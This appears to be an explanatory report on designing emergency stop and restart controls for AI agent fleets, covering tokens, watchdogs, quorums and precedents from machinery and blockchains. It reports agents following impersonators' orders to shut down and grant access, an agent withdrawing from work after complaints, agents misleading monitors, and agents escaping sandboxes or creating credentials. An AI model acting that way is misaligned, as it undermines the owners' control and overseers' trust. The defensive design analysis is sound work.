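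An owner can also accidentally give an agent these rights. The chief operating officer might let an assistant agent manage her calendar with a token that covers her whole account. If that account included the stop page, instructions in a calendar invitation could lead the assistant to halt or restart the business. Her separate hardware keys prevent this unless the authorization server accepts her everyday token in an exchange. The server should accept only a token from a fresh login with her hardware key, and it should allow only named people as actors.

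*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) recommends a similar separation for the right to cancel all of a user's tokens, because anyone with that right can log the user out everywhere. A token that carries this right should carry no other, and no other type of token should include it. The company can apply the same rule to "stop".

### Stopping agents by revoking their own tokens

The agents have tokens too, and cancelling them is another way to stop the harm. If the payment system no longer accepts an agent's token, the agent can't issue refunds, even if both it and the orchestrator ignore every stop message. How fast this works depends on how each service checks tokens.

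Okta's kill switch for AI agents works mainly by stopping an agent from getting new tokens. An administrator manually disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorization server. Tokens the agent already has stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure. The administrator must also be able to reach Okta, which an outage like the one on 9 November could prevent.

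If the example company's agents had one-hour tokens and renewed them at evenly spread times, the runaway refunds would decline steadily over the hour after an administrator disabled the three objects. They would cost about $60,000 (half of 60 minutes at $2,000 a minute). With five-minute tokens, they would cost about $5,000. Tokens this short are in effect expiring permits and have the same drawback, which is that an authorization server outage of more than five minutes halts the whole fleet.

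Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, point out that the existing OAuth method cancels one token at a time and leaves the tokens of an agent's sub-agents valid. Token exchange has a similar gap, because cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel the one issued in exchange. Chen and Su propose a single request that cancels the tokens of an agent and all its descendants, with a reply that lists each agent affected and any failures. In their example, one request covers an agent, three sub-agents and 15 tokens. The request can also suspend an agent for a set number of seconds, but an owner should not use that option in an emergency, because the agent would presumably regain access when the time ran out, without anyone deciding that it was safe.

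Parecki's proposal cancels tokens user by user. The server must cancel refresh tokens, which a program trades for new access tokens. Cancelling the access tokens themselves is only recommended, since it may not be technically possible. A success reply means only that the process has begun. The server can send a separate notice when the process finishes, but it doesn't have to.

Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts that the IETF has not endorsed. Parecki's February version was set to expire on 29 August 2026, and Chen and Su's April version on 29 October. The security section of Chen and Su's draft is still blank, which is a serious gap in a proposal that would let one request disable a whole fleet.

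MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, has a kill switch that blocks an agent's traffic instead of revoking its credentials. It blocks the traffic at neighbouring agents and at the proxies through which the agent reaches its model. An operator can block a single request, a conversation, one agent or everything a customer runs. This avoids the wait for tokens to expire, but a token that someone has already copied would still work at any service outside those proxies. An owner dealing with an intruder should block the traffic first, because that is faster, and then revoke the credentials. Revocation also has little lasting effect if agents can make new credentials, as OpenAI's did in July.

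### Signed approvals for single actions

A token permits a type of action for a period of time. Schrock proposes authorization receipts, which instead record a person's approval of one exact action, so that nobody can use a finance manager's approval of a $7,200 payment for a different payment or for a restart. The proposal is still an individual draft, and Schrock's company develops the protocol. The latest version dates from August 2026 and expires on 10 February 2027.

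Schrock writes that "a receipt is evidence, not authorization", so the authorization server still decides whether the action may go ahead. Anyone with the right public keys can check a receipt offline, but the check doesn't reveal whether the approver's key has since been revoked or whether someone has already used the approval elsewhere. The service that carries out the action must keep its own online record to prevent a second use. The receipt also doesn't prove that the approver understood the request, or that the key's holder is the person listed in the company's directory.

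The draft forbids whoever proposes an action from also approving it. This rule makes sense for payments that agents propose, because it prevents an agent from approving its own request. If it applied to emergency stops, the on-call engineer would need a second person to halt the agents, even at three in the morning.

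## Who may trigger the stop

Nobody checks the on-call engineer's order before the fleet halts, so the company has to choose carefully who can give one. Tokens would make it easy to extend the right to the finance manager, to every employee, or to the orchestrator and the agents themselves. The case for refusing all of them rests on four premises:

1. Anyone who can trigger the full stop can shut down the business, so a false stop does real harm.
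2. Outsiders can turn runtime actors against the company. Text that an agent reads can steer it, and an intruder who takes over an agent gets its credentials.
3. Approvers see the system through the runtime, which chooses what to show them, delivers their requests and may store the settings that make them approvers.
4. Leaving both groups out costs little, because owners and the people they delegate to can stop the fleet soon enough.

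If all four are true, only owners and their delegates should be able to order the full stop, which halts the whole fleet until an owner clears it. A government's order would also go through an owner. The argument doesn't cover smaller measures, such as pausing a single agent.

### A protocol that shuts agents out

*The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026), an Internet-Draft by one independent author, proposes a protocol called AIGCSEP that includes part of this exclusion. The draft is dated 8 June and due to expire on 10 December. The protocol divides an AI system into three "planes". The data plane carries the agents' ordinary work. The service control plane handles diagnostics and performance, and agents can use it. The governance control plane holds the keys and issues stop orders, and Howlett calls it "categorically closed to AI processes".

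Each stop order specifies a level (suspend, terminate or halt) and a scope, which can't extend beyond what the issuer governs. A company could halt its whole fleet, while a family could suspend only the children's AI.

The draft opens the governance plane to any human operator with appropriate authority, including owners, organisations, family members and regulators. It does not exclude approvers, so a company could give its finance manager a key.

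Two of Howlett's examples also weaken the exclusion of software. In one, an anomaly detector on the service plane, which agents can reach, reports that an agent is sending too many transactions, and a "governance module" writes and signs the stop order without any person taking part. In the other, an owner's order to suspend an agent is signed with a "session token key", which the draft lists as belonging to the AI process. This is probably a mistake, but a programmer who copied the example would build a gateway that accepts suspension orders from agents.

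### A stop as a way to attack

Polish trains have a "radio-stop" that anyone with the right transmitter can trigger. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (2023), a locomotive halts when its radio receives three particular tones in a row. The system has no encryption or authentication, so $30 of radio equipment is enough to trigger it. False signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains over one weekend in August 2023 (Radio Poland, *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland*, 2023) and stopped another 25 the following Tuesday (Reuters, *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*, 2023). One of the two men arrested that weekend was a serving police officer.

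Radio and train forums had described the method for years, so a count of past false stops would have poorly predicted how many would occur that week. A railway still has good reason to make such a signal easy to send, because a late stop can cause a collision. The example company, by contrast, mostly risks money, and a false stop costs it $20,000 by the earlier figures.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a controller that freezes an agent's work until a designated person decides what should happen. The agent can also request a freeze itself. Sato warns that an attacker who can trigger freezes can hold up the work, and requires a limit on how often any one agent session may request them.

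### Agents that obey the wrong person

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how easily people can turn agents against their owners in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, sometimes trying to break them.

A researcher changed their display name to match the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel they had been using, Ash noticed that the account's ID number was not the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier suspicious requests. There, Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity and followed orders to shut down, delete its files and give the researcher administrative access.

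Another researcher succeeded without impersonating anyone. Ash had published the names of six lab members without their consent. The researcher, who was one of the six, complained and said each remedy Ash offered was inadequate. Ash removed names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and refused to respond to other users. Its real owner needed only to send a message to make it stay.

If Ash had been authorized to stop a whole fleet, either conversation might have triggered a stop. The study was exploratory, so it shows that such manipulation is possible but not how common it is. The agents resisted some other attempts.

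An agent might also misuse a stop to complete its own task. An agent told to reduce the cost of refunds could halt the agents that issue them, and an agent flagged by a monitor could halt the monitor. The evidence for this is indirect. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) cites research in which malicious agents exaggerated their own performance and misled a monitor into underrating other agents' work. If that monitor had been able to stop agents, the malicious agents might have got it to halt the others.

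An intruder who takes over an agent can use its credentials without persuading anyone. As in the confused deputy problem, the gateway would then receive a valid order that serves the wrong person.

Denying the orchestrator a stop right limits the damage it could do if hijacked, even though it can already end every agent's process. The scheduled job restarts crashed agents within minutes, but the gateway enforces a signed full stop until an owner clears it. A hijacked orchestrator could still end the processes repeatedly. The exclusion gives more protection against ordinary agents, which don't have the orchestrator's power over the rest of the fleet.

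### What approvers see

A careful approver can still judge badly, because much of what they know comes from agents. Sato gives an invented example in which a purchasing agent sends 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the approver's response time has fallen from 45 seconds to under three. The proposed controller would then refuse further approvals from that person for 30 minutes.

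An attacker could exploit that rest period by flooding the approver with trivial requests shortly before an important one. Sato's proposal therefore requires the controller to raise an alarm instead of imposing the rest if more than 40% of the requests that caused the fatigue came from one agent session in the last 15 minutes. The controller must also replace an agent's loaded description of an option with neutral wording and hide the list of approvers from the agent. Sato doesn't report testing these requirements.

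Approvers who are tired, or who see only what an agent shows them, will mostly let harmful actions through, so they are more likely to stop the fleet too late than to stop it needlessly. That is a good reason not to depend on them for the stop, but it doesn't justify forbidding them to trigger it. A hijacked orchestrator could still frighten an approver into a false stop by filling the approval queue with absurd payments.

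The problem with settings is more serious but easier to fix. A program that can edit the permissions table could make any account an approver, including one it controls. If every approver could stop the fleet, the program could also stop it. The approver role should therefore never automatically include the right to stop the fleet. But the chief operating officer could give the finance manager a stop token tied to his own hardware key, as she does for the on-call engineer. Editing the table would not affect the token.

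### The case for letting anyone press the button

Machine safety has long followed the opposite rule. The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop as something that "a single human action" starts, and requires it to work at all times. *ISO13850*, a page by the stop-button seller IDEC, quotes the standard's placement rule. Stop buttons must be within reach of the operator "and others who could need to actuate them", and hand-operated ones should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. The button is red, on a yellow background where practicable, and should have no words on it, so that nobody loses time reading.

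Under the same standard, the decision to press must not "require the consideration of the resultant effects". A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller shouldn't have to think about permission, cost or blame. At the example company, a customer-service employee who notices a surge in refunds has to find someone with a key, and each minute of searching costs $2,000.

The standard can be this permissive because it also makes designers responsible for ensuring that a stop doesn't create new hazards. One way to do this, according to iTeh's summary of the standard, *Safety of machinery*, is to slow the machine under control and cut the power only after it has stopped. Each button normally stops the whole machine, but designers may divide it into sections if stopping everything could create hazards or "unnecessarily affect production". They must also prevent accidental presses, preferably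 through where they place the button.

The ISO standard does not support letting agents press the button, because it defines an emergency stop as requiring a human action. Automatic guards are separate safety functions, and the emergency stop may not replace them. The standard does give reason to question which people the company allows to press the button, especially where a needless stop does little harm.

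US offshore safety rules are harder to dismiss as a precedent, because stopping work on an oil rig is expensive. The rules, published in the eCFR (the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations), require operators to let all personnel stop work "without fear of reprisal" when there is an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The right is limited by the kind of danger, not by rank. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately. The rules thus accept some expensive false stops because a late stop can kill people.

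Some companies take a similar approach to AI. *Distributed Kill Switch*, an unsigned wiki page, describes a "one-vote veto" at Luyan Industries, a Chinese maker of automotive electronics, where any employee can stop a project or a workflow run by agents. A speaker at a talk by the research firm Gartner in May 2026 said Luyan had seen "tremendous" business improvements as a result. No independent evidence confirms this.

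The page recommends letting people stop an agent first and explain later. It says companies should record who ordered each stop but not punish people for it by default, since employees who fear punishment won't use their right to stop agents. Employees also need training, because without it some will stop agents too often and others won't know they can. Although the page defends universal stop rights, it advises companies to let fewer people trigger larger stops. A wide range of staff could block a single email, while only a senior council could end the whole agent programme.

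### Automatic stops

Cohorte AI's *Kill Switches*, documentation for a program that monitors agents, argues that people are too slow to stop an agent in an emergency. A runaway agent can spend $1,000 on model use in minutes or send hundreds of unauthorised emails. The example company's drill supports the argument, since even an owner who was ready took 50 seconds to send the stop order.

The program checks fixed limits after each set of measurements. For example, a company can have it stop any agent that costs more than $5 a minute. Another sample setting stops every agent if any single agent records more than 50,000 events. With that setting, a hijacked agent could halt the whole fleet by generating events, even if the company had never given it the right to trigger a stop. Cohorte AI itself advises users to stop individual agents instead of all of them.

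According to the documentation, the monitor ignores any further events from a stopped agent, and the command that reports an event returns the same empty result whether or not the monitor has accepted it. Nothing in this description prevents a stopped agent from continuing to work unless its own software checks whether it has been stopped, and the monitor would no longer record what the agent did. A watchdog therefore needs control of something the agents can't work without, such as the gateway.

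Fixed limits are better than letting an AI monitor decide whether to trigger the stop. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites Knack and Burke's argument that automated cyber defence should have only limited autonomy, because unrestricted autonomy can cause disruption even in defence. Persuasion also has no effect on a simple counter.

Suppose the example company normally issues at most ten refunds a minute. Its gateway could count refunds and hold all further ones after 30 in a minute. The runaway agents issue forty $50 refunds a minute, so this watchdog would trip after about 45 seconds and $1,500. But an attacker who knew the limit could issue 29 a minute, costing the company $1,450 a minute, without tripping it. A second limit of $20,000 a day would catch this in about 14 minutes. Each extra limit makes the watchdog harder to evade but also makes a false stop more likely,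 for instance on the day of a product recall.

### Votes among agents

In the AIGA protocol, agents can vote to reject a stop but not to trigger one, although Aylward calls the vote a "peer consensus failsafe". Stops come from the authority, the operator, or protected software beneath the agent that reacts automatically to tampering or lost contact. A rejection leads to a restricted mode, which the draft lists as a form of shutdown, so the vote replaces a full shutdown with a partial one.

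As a second defence against a compromised authority, the draft requires signatures from several regions before anyone can shut down a whole fleet. The vote is less convincing. The draft claims that an attacker cannot rig it with fake agents without stealing the protected keys of more than 75% of the agents. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists as a threat an attacker who runs many agents, each with its own valid identity. An attacker who could get enough agents certified would not need to steal any keys.

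Planted text that sways genuine agents is a bigger danger. With ten agents, a majority above 75% requires at least eight votes. If an attacker had an independent 3% chance of misleading each agent, the chance of misleading eight or more would be about 3 in 100 billion. If all ten agents used the same model and read the same text, that chance could be close to 3%. This is another common-cause failure, and it would affect a vote to trigger a stop as much as a vote to reject one.

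### False stops against late stops

Whether to give someone the right to the full stop depends on how much sooner they would end an emergency and how many false stops they would cause. The right is worth giving if

E × t × L > f × F

The right to trigger the stop prevents more loss than it causes only if F, the cost of each extra false stop, is below E × t × L / f. Here E is the number of emergencies a year, t is the average number of minutes saved in each, L is the loss per minute, and f is the number of extra false stops a year.

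The table covers each group separately, using the earlier figures of one emergency a year, a loss of $2,000 a minute and $20,000 for a false stop. It assumes that the owners and on-call engineer take ten minutes on average to stop the fleet. It also assumes that the yearly chance of causing a false stop is 1% for each agent, 2% for each approver and 0.5% for each employee, and that the watchdog causes one every four years.

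| Who gets the right | Minutes saved | False stops a year | Yearly saving | Yearly cost | Worth it if a false stop costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A watchdog outside the runtime | 9 | 0.25 | $18,000 | $5,000 | $72,000 |
| 10 approvers | 2 | 0.2 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 200 agents | 9 | 2 | $18,000 | $40,000 | $9,000 |
| 300 employees | 3 | 1.5 | $6,000 | $30,000 | $4,000 |

With these invented figures, the watchdog should have the right, the agents and the general staff should not, and the approvers break even.

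Who should have the right to trigger the stop depends on the damage the system can do. If the agents lost $20,000 a minute instead of $2,000, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher, and all four groups should have the right. The oil rig is a similar case, because a delay there can be deadly. If the agents checked prescriptions and a false stop cost $1 million, none of the four groups should have the right unless a late stop did correspondingly more damage.

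Whether the watchdog should be allowed to trigger the full stop also depends on the risk of attack. If an attacker managed to set off the watchdog every month, letting it trigger the full stop would be worthwhile only if each false stop cost less than $1,500.

The rights to trigger the stop also overlap. If a watchdog already stops runaway refunds within a minute, letting agents stop them too might save only another half-minute, or $1,000 a year. With two false stops a year, giving agents the right would be worthwhile only if each false stop cost less than $500. The right would lose less of its value for approvers and other staff, because they can notice problems that counters don't measure, such as rude or dishonest replies to customers.

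Smaller stops change the calculation most. Holding only the refunds would save almost as much as stopping the whole fleet in this emergency, because the money is being lost through refunds. If a needless hold costs $500, the watchdog's false alarms would cost $125 a year instead of $5,000. Mistakes by the 300 employees would cost $750 a year, well below the $6,000 the employees might save.

The premise about runtime actors holds up best, because attackers can use planted text and stolen credentials however much a stop costs, and agents add little speed once there is a watchdog. The harm from false stops justifies restrictions only where stops are expensive compared with delays. The rule against approvers, the weakest part of the argument, is also justified only in those cases. Owners and their delegates are quick enough only if the company also has a watchdog, because ten minutes of runaway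 refunds cost as much as a false stop.

### A possible settlement

The company can let many parties take small measures and reserve the full stop for a few named people. The checks can then be lighter where a mistake would do less harm.

| Who | What they may do | What the gateway checks |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | Pause its own task or request a stop | The agent's login, which covers only its own task |
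| Any employee, including an approver | Hold all refunds or another single type of action | An everyday staff login |
| The watchdog | Hold a type of action when it exceeds a limit | Limits that an owner has signed |
| The on-call engineer | Order the full stop during a shift | A delegated token and the engineer's own key |
| An owner | Order the full stop at any time | The owner's hardware key |

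An employee's everyday login may fail in an outage, or a browser agent may misuse it. These risks are acceptable here because the login can only start a hold, and nobody depends on it for the full stop. Each hold alerts the on-call engineer, who checks the payment company's records and decides whether to stop the whole fleet. Employees should also have the engineer's phone number on paper.

Agents could wake the engineer all night with requests. For one type of alert that agents can trigger, Sato allows at most five per session in ten minutes and combines the rest into a single review. The company could combine the agents' requests into one message but always put through calls from people.

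Letting agents pause their own tasks also carries some risk, since text that persuaded all 200 agents to pause would halt much of the business. No permission system can fully prevent this, because an agent can always fail to do its work. But these pauses would not close the gateway or carry an owner's authority.

The last difficulty is that nobody may answer in an emergency. The watchdog might hold the refunds at three in the morning while hijacked agents went on sending emails and ordering stock. An owner can prepare for this by signing a standing order for the gateway to stop the whole fleet if nobody responds to a hold within ten minutes. The decision would still be hers, and the agents couldn't change it. By the earlier estimate, neither owner nor the engineer would answer in 0.2% of night-time emergencies, so an attacker who tripped the watchdog at night would have about a 1 in 500 chance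 of halting the fleet.

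## Who may restart the system, and on what proof

If that standing order halts the fleet at three in the morning, the agents stay halted until an owner wakes up. Letting the orchestrator restart them once the refunds look normal would shorten the wait, but halted agents issue no refunds, so the refunds would look normal even if nobody had fixed the fault. An orchestrator with that power could also clear a stop a minute after an owner ordered it, so owners couldn't rely on the stop to keep the system halted.

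### Waiting against a wrong restart

An owner orders a full stop because she no longer trusts something in the runtime, often without knowing what. An intruder may control the orchestrator, an agent may have planted text in its memory, or the scheduled job may be running code that an agent altered. If any runtime actor could authorize the restart, the decision would depend on the parts she no longer trusts.

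Barring software from restarting the system also costs less than barring it from triggering the stop. An agent that could trigger the stop might save a few minutes of runaway refunds at $2,000 a minute, while an agent that could restart the fleet would save only idle time. If the $20,000 cost of an unneeded halt covers a four-hour afternoon, idle time costs about $83 a minute, or 1/24 as much as the refunds.

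The same comparison shows how long the owners should spend checking before they restart. An inspection is worthwhile if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > W × t

Here p₀ is the chance that an immediate restart brings the emergency back, and p₁ is the same chance after an inspection. L is the loss from a wrong restart, W is the hourly cost of staying halted, and t is the length of the inspection in hours. Suppose a four-hour inspection lowers the chance from 30% to 5%, staying halted costs $5,000 an hour, and a wrong restart causes another hour of runaway refunds, which costs $120,000. The inspection then saves $30,000 on average and costs $20,000. If staying halted cost more than $7,500 an hour, the company would do better to restart immediately.

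Halting some AI systems can be dangerous. A hospital might use one to watch patients' readings for early signs of infection, and patients could die while it is halted. A grid operator might use one to match power stations to demand, and a region could lose power without it. The ISO standard for emergency stops on machines addresses this kind of problem. It exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it forbids emergency stops from impairing other protective functions, such as fire suppression.

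A hospital's best protection is a fallback prepared in advance, such as extra nurses or an older program with fixed alarm limits. The fallback lowers W, which gives the owners time to inspect the AI system. Without a fallback, they may have to restart a system they don't fully trust, so they should decide beforehand which functions to restart first. Even then, the system should not decide whether to restart, because an intruder inside it could fake a medical emergency to justify it.

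### The stop controls in Gloamy and ZeroClaw

Some agent software with public source code already makes restarting harder than stopping. One example is Gloamy, a runtime for AI agents. The emergency-stop module in version 0.1.7 offers four levels: a full stop, a network cut-off, a block on listed web domains and a freeze on listed tools.

The function that engages a stop takes only the level as input, so it requires no credential. The function that resumes work can require a one-time code. If the operator has turned on that requirement, the module rejects a missing or wrong code and the stop remains in place. Otherwise, anyone who can run the command can resume work.

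The module records the stop in a file. It writes each new version to a temporary file and then swaps it in, so a crash halfway through cannot leave half a record. The runtime reads the file when it starts, so a stop survives a restart of the program. This matters because restarting is a routine repair. The operations guide for ZeroClaw, a closely related runtime, tells operators to restart an unhealthy service after noting its state. If the module finds a record it can't read or interpret, it assumes a full stop.

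An operator can clear each level separately. Lifting the full stop leaves a network cut-off or a frozen tool in place, so the operator can bring the system back in parts. One weakness is that the record stores the full stop as a single yes or no, so if two people have each ordered a full stop for different reasons, one resume command clears both orders.

Gloamy's module matches the one ZeroClaw added in February with *feat(security): add otp and estop phase-1 foundation* (2026), so its strengths and faults affect users of both projects. ZeroClaw's *The security model* describes the command as halting all in-progress tool calls, which are actions such as running a program or opening a web page.

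ZeroClaw ships with both the emergency stop and the one-time codes switched off. According to its February settings guide, the requirement for a code to resume is on by default. In that version, an owner who switched on the stop but not the codes could halt the agents, but the resume command would fail with an error. Leaving the agents stopped is the safer outcome, but an owner might first discover the problem during an emergency.

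### A record and a secret on the agent's own machine

The one-time code is the six-digit kind that an authenticator app displays. In simplified form,

code = six digits of HMAC(secret, time ÷ 30 seconds)

The app and the runtime both have the secret, so they calculate the same code. ZeroClaw's February version also accepts the previous and next codes, to allow for differences between clocks. It can go on accepting a code for five minutes after its first use, so the codes are not strictly "one-time". The June 2026 version of Revka, another runtime with very similar code, keeps track of codes that have already worked, which a program must do to refuse them a second time.

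A more basic difficulty is where ZeroClaw stores the stop record and the secret. By default, the record is in the user's home folder. ZeroClaw generates the secret itself and stores it, encrypted, in its own settings folder. But the runtime has to decrypt the secret to check a code, so encryption gives little protection against someone who controls the runtime. Anyone who can read the secret can calculate valid codes, and anyone who can write to the record can change the runtime's halted status. Treating a damaged record as a full stop protects against accidental damage, but not against someone who forges a valid record.

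ZeroClaw defends against this with a sandbox that normally confines the agent's tools to one working folder and keeps the runtime's secrets from them. If the operator switches on the codes, the agent also needs one by default to run a command or write a file. The resume code is therefore about as secure as the sandbox around the agent. Operators can weaken that sandbox, and ZeroClaw's *Security-first, with escape hatches* describes a preset that disables the guardrails altogether. The same page calls an agent with such abilities "a privileged process". Even recent Claude models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in about 3% of test scenarios.

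For one person running an agent on a laptop, this may be good enough. The stop works without a login, and the code prevents a careless restart. The example company needs more, because its agents can spend money and edit software. Its gateway keeps the stop record outside the cluster. The gateway needs only the owners' public keys to check a restart order, and an intruder can't use those keys to sign one. If the gateway relied on one-time codes instead, an intruder who copied the secret behind them could generate valid codes immediately.

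The gateway must also start in a halted state whenever its power returns. Otherwise, if the on-site technician cut the power on an owner's order, anyone could restart the agents without authorization by switching it back on. The drawback is that an ordinary power failure also leaves the agents halted until the owners act.

### One holder to stop, two to restart

A stronger login protects against a thief without the owner's key, but a thief who has both her key and her PIN can still restart the agents. A quorum, a rule that m of n named holders must agree, protects against that too. If each holder is available with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least m of them are available is

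P(at least m of n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The same formula gives the chance of misuse if p is the chance that an attacker controls a holder.

Suppose the company makes its chief executive a third owner. Suppose also that each of the three is reachable 90% of the time, and that an attacker controls each 1% of the time. If any one of them can act, someone is available 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³), but an attacker can act about 3% of the time (1 − 0.99³). If two must agree, at least two are available 97.2% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³), and an attacker can act about 0.03% of the time (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³).

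Requiring a second holder thus makes misuse about 100 times less likely, but makes failure to reach enough people 28 times more likely. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which failure costs more. The table is based on one emergency a year and one attempt at misuse whenever an attacker controls enough holders. As before, a failed stop or a wrong restart costs $120,000, and an unneeded halt or a delayed restart costs $20,000.

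| Who must agree | Enough holders available | Attacker can act | Expected yearly loss if the rule governs stopping | Expected yearly loss if the rule governs restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% | $714 | $3,584 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | $3,366 | $596 |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% | $32,520 | $5,420 |

The company should let any one owner stop the agents and require two to restart them. Requiring all three for either order would be a mistake, because one person on holiday could block it. The calculation would change if halts were very harmful. At a hospital where a delayed restart did as much harm as a wrong one, the second and third columns would carry equal weight, and requiring two of the three owners would still have a slightly lower combined risk than requiring one, at about 2.8% against 3.1%.

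These figures depend on the holders being independent. If 10% of the ways an attacker could take control of a holder would work on all three at once, the beta-factor model puts the chance of misuse under the two-of-three rule at about 0.12% (0.001 + 3 × 0.009²), four times the earlier figure. If all of them would, the chance is 1% however many signatures are required. Shared problems with reaching people affect the stop most. If one-tenth of the occasions when an owner is unreachable affect all three, the chance that nobody can order a stop rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

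Key holders can share a weakness even if they keep their keys in different cities. All three might rely on the same assistant to arrange their devices, or judge the fleet's condition from the same dashboard. An intruder who controlled the dashboard could persuade two honest holders to sign a restart. Each holder should check evidence from a different outside source, such as the payment company's records or the cloud provider's list of running machines.

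### Resetting a machine without starting it

Factories treat resetting a machine after an emergency stop and restarting it as separate steps. Under the ISO standard, an emergency stop must hold until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command may work until then. The reset "shall not initiate machine start up", so someone has to press a separate control to start the machine. The standard also requires instructions that tell users to inspect the machine before they reset it.

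*When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, a page by the safety equipment maker Pilz, explains that in a plant with several linked machines, a person must reset the stop at the button that triggered it, not from a central control room, and only after removing the hazard. If that person can't see the whole danger area from the button, the plant may add further reset controls. ISO 13849-1, a related standard on control systems, requires the reset control to be outside the guarded area, according to Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely*. The forum post *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, which reproduces a clause of that standard, adds that a reset may succeed only if all the safety functions are working.

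None of these rules requires the person at the button to log in. A worker beside the press can see whether a colleague's hand is still in it, but an owner with a tablet can't see what 200 agents are about to do, and the company can't see who is holding the tablet. The owner's signature therefore has to replace physical presence, and evidence from outside the runtime has to replace looking at the machine. The requirement to reset at the original button is less useful here, because the owner may have lost the tablet she used to stop the system.

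Separating reset from start carries over well to AI systems. At the example company, the first order lets the gateway accept connections again but permits no payments, emails or stock orders. The team watches for several minutes. If anything in the cluster tries to act, some program has started by itself, and the team finds it before it can do harm. The owners sign a second order, which permits work, only after this check.

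Users of the Opentrons Flex, a laboratory robot, can resume an experiment after pausing it in the software, but pressing the emergency stop always cancels the experiment. An AI fleet should likewise discard its task queue after an emergency, because the queue may contain the tasks that caused it. Staff can then re-enter any orders that customers still need.

### Pause and resume roles on blockchains

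Lending and trading services that run on blockchains have gone further than factories in giving the powers to stop and restart a system to different people. Their software holds customers' money and carries out transactions automatically, so many include an emergency pause. On Euler, holders of one role can put part of the system into read-only mode, and holders of a different role can restore it after a false alarm. Granite's *Guardians* describes a service that guardians can pause but only the governance process can resume. Ref Finance's *Protocol's pause control procedure* describes contracts that guardians can pause but only the owner can reactivate. Resuming is the more powerful right, and Gearbox's *Pausable/Unpausable admin* describes the pausing role's permissions as "softer".

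Not every system separates the power to pause from the power to restart. Maple's *Emergency Pause* gives each of two roles both powers. This requires fewer people, but a thief who gained either role could lift a pause during an attack. Documents of this kind show what designers consider prudent, but they don't measure how much theft the separation has prevented.

An attack on Kelp DAO on 18 April 2026 shows how an emergency pause works in practice. Kelp issues a token called rsETH and uses a bridge to move it between blockchains. At 17:35 UTC, an attacker sent the bridge a forged message and received 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. Kelp's emergency group froze its main contracts 46 minutes later, which blocked two further attempts, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). The group used a multisig, an account that normally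 needs several people's signatures. Collecting signatures is slower than letting one person pause the contracts, although some of the 46 minutes presumably passed before anyone noticed the theft.

The restart took weeks. In May, Kelp announced that it had finished a security update and would replace the stolen tokens in stages over two weeks. It planned to allow withdrawals again about 24 hours after the first stage (The Block's *Kelp DAO, Aave to resume rsETH operations*). Kelp needed that time to find the money as well as fix the fault, so a careful restart doesn't have to take as long.

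Other services froze parts of their systems too. KPK's *rsETH Exploit* (2026), a report to the members of another protocol, Balancer, says that a freeze on the lending service Compound protected the Balancer treasury's positions there. One of the frozen markets had reopened by 27 April. The treasury lost no money, and the wait of about nine days did it little harm.

Kelp's loss also shows why a quorum needs holders with separate information. The bridge accepted a message after one verifier had confirmed it, and the attacker didn't steal that verifier's keys (Galaxy). BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) explains that the attacker corrupted the data source the verifier relied on. A second verifier would have helped only if it had used a different source.

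### From the stop to a working system

A valid signature proves that an owner wants the agents restarted, but not that they are safe to run. *Emergency Pause Runbook*, an example procedure for blockchain teams by Patka, Arone and colleagues, has signers check only a few essentials before a pause. Afterwards, the team finds the root cause, fixes it, tests the fix and resumes "with full verification (not emergency process)". Restarting an AI fleet takes some extra work, because the agents may have altered its software and copied its keys.

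The team first preserves the evidence by copying the logs, the queue, the agents' memory and the machines' disks to storage that nothing in the cluster can reach. If the gateway has cut the agents off but the machines are still on, the team can also copy the machines' working memory, which is lost when they are turned off. ZeroClaw's signed receipts for tool calls would help because each contains a fingerprint of the one before, so altering one invalidates those that follow. The team should still compare the receipts with the payment company's records, because the runtime may not have recorded everything.

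The team then replaces every credential the runtime could reach, including keys that show no sign of misuse. Working from a clean computer, it starts with any credential that can create others and removes every account it can't explain. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts after its agents' escape in July. The team must cancel the old keys and issue new ones before any agent runs again. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could collect the new keys too.

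Next, the team rebuilds the cluster from a known state instead of cleaning the old machines. Finding a copy that predates the fault is difficult. The bug behind Microsoft's November email outage had been in its software since July, so a copy from October would have contained it. At the example company, agents edit the software, so the team has to review every change they made after the date of the chosen copy before keeping it. The team also has to leave out the agents' stored memory, because planted instructions could survive the rebuild there.

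Finally, the owners restart the fleet in part. The commands in ZeroClaw's *Commands Reference* (2026) allow an operator to restore the network, one web domain or one tool at a time. The example company might proceed like this:

| Stage | What the agents may do | What the team checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft replies for staff to send | Nothing tries to bypass the gateway |
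| 2 | Issue refunds of up to $50, at most ten a minute | The payment company's records match the orders |
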